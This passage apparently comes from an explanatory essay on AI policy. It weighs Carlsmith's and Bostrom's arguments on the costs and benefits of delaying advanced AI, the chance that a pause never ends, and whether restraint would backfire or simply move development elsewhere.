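If safe, advanced AI would save lives, even a perfectly run delay would lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and concludes that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most. About 0.75 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.

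For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith weighs delay against the risk of other existential catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, which he puts at roughly 0.1 percent a year. A delay that cut the risk from AI by half a percentage point a year would then be worth it for humanity's future but not for people now alive. He thinks early safety research could easily reduce the risk by more than either figure for at least a few years, and he gives future generations a lot of weight. He also rejects demands for a formal proof of safety before a pause can end, because past some point waiting adds more risk than it removes.

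A temporary halt might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues there is a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice, and the ban on human cloning has outlasted the early alarm over Dolly. But Carlsmith thinks a halt lasting decades would be hard to sustain because better methods would keep making it easier to cheat. Waiting for stronger evidence carries a different risk. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how changes in AI and in the world could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. Carlsmith proposes starting now to build the means of stopping, and deciding later when to use them.

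The deployment premise is a prediction about what people will do, so it would still be true if a delay were wise but nobody managed to impose one. If governments banned every capable agent and enforced the ban everywhere, the premise would be false, even if the ban were foolish and led to many deaths. The argument that restraint could backfire still affects the prediction, because officials who think a rule will backfire are less likely to pass it.

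Most of the backfire arguments imply that restraint is possible. Someone who fears that regulators will cripple American AI or ban it indefinitely must believe that regulators can stop a company from deploying a model. The exception is the argument that development would move elsewhere. If it is right, restraint keeps a careful developer's agent off the market, but a less careful developer deploys a similar one, so agents whose alignment is in doubt are still deployed.
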